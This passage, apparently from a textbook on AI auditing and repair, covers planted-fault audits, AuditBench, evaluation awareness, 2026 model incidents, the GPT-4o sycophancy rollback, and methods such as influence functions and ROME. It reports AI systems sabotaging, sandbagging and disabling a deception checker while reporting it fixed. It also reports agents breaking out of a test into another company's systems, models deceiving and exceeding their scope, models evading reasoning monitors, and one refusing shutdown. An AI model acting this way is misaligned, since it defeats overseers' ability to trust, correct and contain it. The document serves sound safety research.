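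The trials are often not independent. Inspectors might produce 10,000 prompts by writing 100 templates and varying the names and numbers in each 100 times. If all the versions of a template pass or fail together, the inspectors have in effect run only 100 trials, and the bound is 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million. Most sets of tests probably fall between this case and full independence.

The tests may also differ from real use. If they leave out a type of request that makes up 2% of use, and the model always fails on it, users will see 20,000 failures in every million requests, however many tests the model passed. One of the AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so it could pass any number of tests that don't mention Anthropic.

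A deliberate search for failures uses prompts that are much harder than ordinary ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that the absolute scores from their automated search are not meaningful, because they depend on an arbitrary and adversarial mix of prompts. The scores can still show that one model behaves worse than another. Once developers have trained a model to pass a particular set of tests, passing them is weak evidence of how it will behave in new cases.

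### Blind audits

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so it is hard to know what an inspection missed. In a blind audit, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had four teams with different levels of access search a model for a planted objective, *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of better access from the skill of the people who had it.

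People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, but automated agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that played the game with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. In one run, the agent suspected from the interpretability tools that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with the model. Single agents solved the game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on their first ideas. When another process ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do less well on a new one.

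Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own checks before release would catch a model that sabotages the company. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from 700 instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real inspections then classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the two harmless models. In one conversation, a model had to repair a program that checked other models for signs of deception but kept running out of memory. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs, which left the program unable to detect anything, and reported the problem as fixed.

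The automated part of the audit flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It scored nearly all the individual conversations correctly, but averaging thousands of scores hid the evidence. For example, if 10 of 2,100 conversations score 9 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.03. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Anyone who reports only a model's average score can therefore miss a rare but serious fault.

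This test was easy in one respect, because the saboteurs sometimes did things that were obviously deliberate. In a harder audit, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) put models trained to underperform alongside harmless but odd ones. The inspectors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five with more tools.

### Comparing the tools on 56 models

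AuditBench tests inspection tools on many planted faults instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and looking up test answers. They planted each behaviour in copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B by *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some copies were trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved this way. Many of the copies readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The weaker version of this training used only examples of good answers, and the stronger version also penalised disclosure. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two strengths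 of training against disclosure produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It questioned each model under a limit on how much text it could write, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess matched. The investigator made 16 attempts per model with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
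|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages, with a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the investigator supplies plain text without the usual chat format and lets the model continue it. In user-message sampling, the model writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. None of these methods requires access to activations. They helped only when a second model produced many different prompts, partly because the investigator often didn't use them otherwise. For example, the investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available.

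Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Text completion with a second model succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. It may have worked so well because it uses plain text, as their training did. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

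Tools that read or change activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The tools sometimes produced good evidence that the investigator didn't use. On the model that looks up test answers, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

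AuditBench has no harmless models, so its success rates do not count false alarms.

### Planted and natural faults

A tool's failure to find a planted fault is direct evidence of a weakness, while a success applies mainly to faults of a similar kind. Anthropic's automated search found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it may find a different share of a real model's faults, because the researchers chose the ten and natural faults may include kinds that nobody has thought of.

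Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a network's activity, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, while a fault that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse. In another respect natural faults may be easier to find, since nobody trained the pneumonia models to deny that they relied on asthma. But inspectors of a real model don't know how many faults it has, so they can't tell when to stop looking. The tools can also find tendencies that nobody planted, such as the drift of Claude 4's conversations into a state of "spiritual bliss", which Anthropic's search found.

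These audits all used ordinary language models, so their results cannot show whether a network built for inspection is easier to audit. One candidate is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe. Before it produces a word, its activations pass through a layer with more than 33,000 named concepts, plus an unnamed part for everything else. The word's logit is exactly the sum of their contributions:

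logit of a word = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of the unnamed part

If the word "refuse" had a logit of 6, an inspector might see that the concept of credit risk contributed 3, the concept of formal letters 1 and the unnamed part 2. The inspector could then suppress the credit risk concept and see what the model writes instead. Madsen and colleagues report that the model scores within about 10% of the average for models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

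A planted behaviour might run mostly through the unnamed part, where the labels would not help. A fair comparison would plant the same behaviours in Steerling-8B and in an ordinary model of similar size, include harmless copies of both, and give the inspectors equal time with each.

### What post-hoc tools miss

The asthma pattern is an example of a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image networks to rely on planted shortcuts and checked whether common explanation methods would reveal them. Some of the methods highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output. Others measure the influence of a named concept, or list the training pictures that mattered most. The methods were ineffective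 when the user did not know which shortcut to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The highlighting methods also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in networks that did not use it. (Adebayo is also one of the makers of Steerling-8B, and so has a stake in the alternative.)

A probe can also mislead by finding information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the loan network from the previous section had a third hidden neuron whose activation was the applicant's age, with a weight of zero in the score. A probe would read the age perfectly, although age never affected a decision. An ablation would reveal the mistake, because setting the neuron to zero would leave every score unchanged. Such interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but Gao and colleagues point out that the results of interventions are very fine-grained. It isn't easy to work out how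 the whole model behaves from thousands of facts about single neurons.

Sparse autoencoders can produce convincing features even from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied them to language models with random weights. By standard measures, the features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. Some of the structure probably came from the input text. A sensible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the concept, and researchers need a network with random weights as a baseline.

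People who find these tools useful can answer that an inspector needs testable ideas more than a complete explanation. In AuditBench, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features concerned government and regulation, so the investigator asked the model about AI policy until the bias showed. If a feature had pointed to the wrong subject, the questions would have revealed no bias.

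This reply is reasonable if false leads are quick to rule out, but they can take up much of a short inspection. Steering towards honesty often made the AuditBench models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator then spent its time on these. Even in the AI regulation case, the sparse autoencoder did worse than prefilling with a second model and text completion, which each succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. The evidence supports using post-hoc tools to suggest where to look and confirming each suggestion with a behavioural test, but not treating a clean reading of the activations as proof that a fault is absent.

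### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the 3/n bound calculated from 10,000 clean tests applies to its behaviour in tests but not in ordinary use.

Developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more often than the company's earlier models. According to the news publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, also mentioned tests much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But these counts are incomplete. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it does not always put into words.

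Researchers can search a model's activations for what its output leaves out. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's tests, describes an experiment in which researchers damped the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. Some kinds of bad behaviour then became modestly more common, so the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. The size of the effect may differ in other models.

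*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in a later model. It adds that the models judging the test results came largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its blind spots. The critique argues that some of the conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

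More realistic tests and checks on the model's behaviour after release would reduce the problem. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its tests of Astra. It also monitors for misbehaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

### What developers reported in 2026

AI companies publish much of their inspection evidence in *system cards*, documents that describe a model's abilities and the tests it went through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk of harm from the model's own unwanted behaviour) Anthropic had already rated very low. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, and its tests showed no new worrying tendencies.

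In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It had become less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The "very low" rating had rested on inspections like those described above, and events outside the planned tests changed it.

Anthropic also uses interpretability tools in these inspections. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were wrong. If this reading is correct, explaining the rules to the model more clearly would probably not be enough to prevent such actions.

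In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, left a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a test for Astra, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, but the test resembles an incident that OpenAI already knew about, and if it had 200 cases, the 95% upper bound on Astra's rate would still be 1.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, a finding that comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try.

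On 28 September OpenAI said that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, did not always say accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that the model did worse on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not identify.

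Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports another improvement in the model, which was less likely to stop before completing a task. Jain said it is hard to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. For example, the model should work around a missing file but not a missing permission.

The case shows that an inspection can stop a release, even when a company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It also shows why developers have to repeat the whole inspection for each version, since Astra's good result on staying in scope did not carry over to its successor. OpenAI's stated reasons for stopping the release all concern the model's behaviour. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI now plans to investigate the cause of the decline, which is the first step in debugging.

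### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

OpenAI applied its own standard to GPT-6.1 Astra, but European law will set the standard for some uses of AI. Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for judging whether people are creditworthy. Providers must design these systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" to let the organisations that use them interpret the output and use it appropriately. In the loan example, the provider is the company that sells the network and the user is the bank.

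The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and the measures that let people oversee it. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain an output.

Article 13 requires less than Rudin proposes. It doesn't forbid black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well, and it doesn't define how much transparency is sufficient. A provider could try to comply by supplying an ordinary network with a post-hoc explanation tool and good instructions. The evidence on shortcuts suggests that a bank shouldn't rely on the explanation tool alone to find faults the provider missed.

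These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A general-purpose language model is not a high-risk system by itself and has separate rules, but a credit-scoring product built on one would have to meet Article 13.

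## Repairing a network after it has failed in use

Some faults get past every inspection, and developers then have to find and repair them while people are using the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. (Sycophancy is the developers' word for flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong.)

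### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates by first fine-tuning the model on good example answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

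An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery although neither signal has changed.

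OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But no test measured flattery, and user approval was a poor check on a model that had learned to please users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the good test results over their impressions and released the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

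The rollback removed the fault without anyone having to find its cause, but it also removed any improvements from the update, such as its use of newer data. The software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account to the report that engineers write after a service outage (Willison (2025)). Such reports often trace the outage to a faulty line of code or a wrong setting. OpenAI's "early assessment", however, was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the flattery. To find out which changes were responsible, it could have retrained the model with different ones left out. With three changes, testing every combination would take eight training runs.

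Outsiders had less information. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from the faulty version and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. He found differences that might have encouraged flattery, but comparing system prompts could not have revealed a change in the reward signals.

### Comparing the network before and after

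A developer that has kept both versions of a model can compare their activations as well as their instructions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this for a different fault in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Earlier work had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with 6,000 examples of insecure code. On 44 test questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 17.7% of the answers were now misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had an even stronger effect.

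Wang and colleagues looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. If a feature helps cause the fault, adding it to the original model should produce bad answers, and subtracting it from the faulty model should remove them.

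Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 57%. Other features concerned sarcasm and satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. In their explanation, imitating a bad character makes bad advice easier to predict, so fine-tuning strengthened the imitation, which then also affected answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features for a helpful assistant became weaker after the same kind of fine-tuning.

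The comparison also revealed a problem before the ordinary test did. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but the model began to fail the test only with more bad examples. However, the researchers had selected this feature because they already knew what fault to look for. They also found it among the top 100 features without using the test questions, but someone would still have had to read through the list and recognise which ones mattered.

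The method has two further weaknesses, which two of the same researchers later described. It needs a closely related model without the fault, and the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore worked with the faulty model alone. They collected pairs of good and bad answers that it had given to the same prompts, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the bad ones:

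contribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient, which measures how the loss on the answer changes as the activation changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer. Suppose a feature is 2 units more active than usual and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.4. Its contribution is 0.8, so returning it to its average would make the answer about e^0.8, or 2.2, times less likely. A feature at its usual level scores zero, however strongly it could affect the answer. The researchers subtracted each feature's score for the good answer and averaged the results over all the pairs. The subtraction largely cancels the scores of features that affect both answers equally.

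They applied the method to a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, a fault much like the one in the April update. Using 148 pairs of answers, they found more features that could turn the behaviour on or off than they did by comparing two models. The top feature was the same as for a model with emergent misalignment. It was associated with provocative political writing, and steering with it raised undesirable validation by 40% and misaligned answers by 53%. Nobody has explained why one feature affects both. The formula is also approximate, since it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature changes.

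### Influence functions

Features can show what changed inside a network, but a developer who wants to correct the training data has to know which examples were responsible. The direct way to find out is to remove one example, retrain and see what changes, which would take a separate training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a model output q, the influence is

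I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change if each weight increased slightly. ∇L(q) is the same list for the output q. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, amplifies changes to the weights that barely raise that loss. A large positive value means that removing z would make the model less likely to produce q.

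A model with a single weight uses that weight as its prediction of how many days any parcel will take. The training parcels took 2, 4 and 9 days, so the best prediction is their average, 5. With a loss of ½(prediction − actual)², the gradient is the prediction minus the actual time, and H is 1. The gradient is −3 for a new parcel that took 8 days and −4 for the 9-day training parcel, so the influence is 12. Dividing this by the number of training examples gives an estimate that removing the 9-day parcel would raise the loss on the new parcel by 4. The prediction would actually drop to 3, and the loss would rise by 8. The estimate has the right direction but is too small, because the formula is derived for a tiny change and this one removes a third of the data.

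In a large language model the gradients have billions of entries, and a full Hessian for a billion weights would have 10¹⁸. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that made the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. This suggests that the larger model had drawn on stories about wanting to survive.

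Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text, and calculated influences for the models before fine-tuning. They would therefore have missed a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which arose later in training. They also note that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the results of retraining.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They took the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether influence functions pointed to the sentences. In their largest model, up to 86% of the top ten results for one grammatical pattern came from these sentences, but only 30% did for another, which an ordinary keyword search found every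 time. For facts, the best figures were 26% and 35%, depending on the training text. Many of the other results were indirectly relevant. For a fact about Paris and France, for example, the method often returned sentences that mentioned only one of them.

The retraining results also suggest that deleting data may not remove a fault. Removing the sentences behind the tested facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only about 3 to 4 percentage points. The models could often still guess the answers from other evidence, just as a pneumonia model without the asthma column could learn some of the pattern from wheezing. Sindlinger and colleagues did not repeat their training runs with other random seeds and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or word fragments), so the figures may differ in a repeat or for larger models.

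Data searches have worked better on the small datasets used for fine-tuning. In *Concept Influence* (2026), removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced emergent misalignment on every dataset. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model worse than training on the full mixture. The scoring method that worked best measured each example's influence on an internal concept instead of on one particular answer. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found examples that raised or lowered misalignment, but could not explain what they had in common. Advice that was more wrong or more assertive tended to score higher, but choosing examples by these qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence score. The most influential examples differed between models. A developer may therefore be able to remove harmful data without understanding why it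 does harm, but would have to repeat the search for each model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture.

### Searching the training text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words the model produced. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models, for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

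The speed comes from an index made in advance, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To look up a phrase, the program finds where it would fall in this order and compares it with the entries on either side. If the text contains no exact match, one of these two entries matches the longest opening part of the phrase found anywhere in the text. OLMoTrace does this from every position in the answer at once and keeps the longest matches. It then narrows these to the most distinctive, which are those whose word frequencies, multiplied together, give the smallest product. A typical answer of 458 tokens leaves 23 matches. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each match and shows those most relevant to the whole conversation first.

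In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a competition mathematics problem, and OLMoTrace found a step of its calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data. The model may have learned the step there, but Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output. The search also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the search worked poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

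OpenAI suspected that the fault in the GPT-4o update lay in how the reward signals combined. If so, neither a text search nor an influence function would have explained it, even though a search for "what a brilliant idea" would find many documents. The most useful record was the list of what had changed since the last good version.

All these methods depend on what the developer kept. Comparing versions requires the weights of a version without the fault, and preferably checkpoints between that version and the faulty one. A data search requires the exact training text, including the examples from later stages. A company that buys a model from another usually has neither the earlier weights nor the training text. Developers also need to record the reward signals and their weighting, the system prompts and the answers that failed. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o in a day only because it still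 had the earlier version and could run it.

### Five ways to change the system

After a failure, a developer can change the programs around the network, adjust its weights, or switch to another version. A filter is a separate program that checks users' messages or the model's answers and blocks or replaces some of them. It could catch a banned phrase or a request for a dangerous recipe, but it would have trouble catching flattery, because a model can endorse a bad business plan in neutral language. The fault also stays in the network and may reappear when someone finds wording that the filter misses.

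| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | Often hours | Cases the filter recognises | Blocks some harmless uses |
| Direct weight editing | Minutes for one fact | Usually one fact or association | May change neighbouring facts or leave contradictions |
| Fine-tuning | Minutes to days, plus testing | A whole type of behaviour | May weaken other abilities or bring back old faults |
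| Retraining | Weeks or months for a large model | Anything learned from the data | May produce a model with different faults |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything the update changed | Loses the update's improvements and restores old faults |

The times are rough guides, except the one for GPT-4o, and exclude the time needed to discover the fault and find its cause, which can take much longer than the repair. A developer can combine methods, as OpenAI did when it changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. Of the five methods, only retraining can remove bad data from the model's training history, but Sindlinger and colleagues' results on facts show that the behaviour may remain even then.

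### Editing one fact

Direct editing comes closest to correcting a line in a program. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one of the network's weight matrices as a memory that turns a *key* into a *value*. When the model reads "Paris", activations inside the network form a key k, and the matrix W converts it into a value Wk that helps later layers produce "France". To make the model say "Italy", ROME first searches for a value v that would produce that answer. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, it then adds a small correction Δ to the matrix so that

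(W + Δ)k ≈ v

In its simplest form the correction is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

This is a *rank-one* matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row. It moves the value for "Paris" from Wk to v, and it moves the values for other keys in proportion to their overlap with k. If the key for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the key for "Marseille" is (0.3, 0.95), the value for "Marseille" moves 0.3 times as far, and the model may start to place Marseille in Italy too. ROME reduces this effect by using statistics about typical keys to choose a correction that disturbs them less.

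ROME uses *causal tracing* to choose which layer to edit. This method runs the model on a prompt and saves the activations, then runs it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually ruins the answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. During the noisy run, the method restores the saved activations at one place at a time. If restoring a layer brings the right answer back, that layer carried information about the fact. On average, restoring early and middle layers had the strongest effect, so ROME edits there.

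*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at different layers. Many facts appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and a related method edit, but edits at the methods' layers still worked. At ROME's default layer, edits were on average 99% successful, and facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across the tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

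The choice of layer may usually matter less than it seems, because edits worked more than 96% of the time in every layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result still contradicts the assumption that an engineer has to find where a network stores a fact before changing it. An engineer repairs a rule-based program where the fault is, but information in a network passes through many layers on its way to the output, so an edit in one layer can probably override what another has stored. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the editing task, and in the one most like causal tracing, the tracing results helped predict success, but choosing the same early-to-middle layer every time still worked better.

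Some later work skips the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at a preset layer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) found that ROME's rank-one correction leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, which can help an inspector work out which layer someone has edited.

An edit should carry over to different wordings of the same fact without changing similar facts. Researchers test the wordings with paraphrases, such as "Paris is situated in", and the similar facts with prompts about neighbours, such as Marseille. In the original ROME experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J changed every target fact but made the model wrong on nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts. ROME did well on both tests.

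These tests leave out facts that follow from the edited one. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a consistent model would also give new answers about the tower's country, the local language and the directions from the Louvre. ROME computes a value that produces the new answer to one kind of prompt, and nothing in its calculation requires these other answers to change. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) uses a small artificial network to study how ROME and three other editing methods can damage the way a model represents its facts. An engineer who edits one fact therefore needs to test the facts that follow from it as well as neighbouring facts. Editing would also have been a poor repair for GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in answers on any subject and had no single key to change.

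### Fine-tuning away a fault

Fine-tuning suits faults of this kind better, because its examples can cover many situations. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o version they had fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples, the share of misaligned answers dropped from 17.7% to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, lowered it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so it had kept more of the specific habit behind the general fault. Wang and colleagues note that some other misaligned behaviours did not return fully to normal, and that their results do not mean that light fine-tuning can repair every fault.

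The strongest evidence for repair comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They tested whether AI agents could find effective repairs by themselves for ten common faults in small public models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already automated fine-tuning against sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules).

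For each fault, Chen and colleagues ran five agents in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or on answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and built on one another's methods.

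The score for each benchmark was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test would have closed half the gap to the maximum score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so that a method could not offset failure on one test with success on another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

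| Fault | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | 79% |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The leading methods also improved results for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations with Petri, the automated auditing tool from the previous section, the repaired models did better on almost every fault. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests. When the agents optimised for just one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

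Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

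In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this kind of audit.

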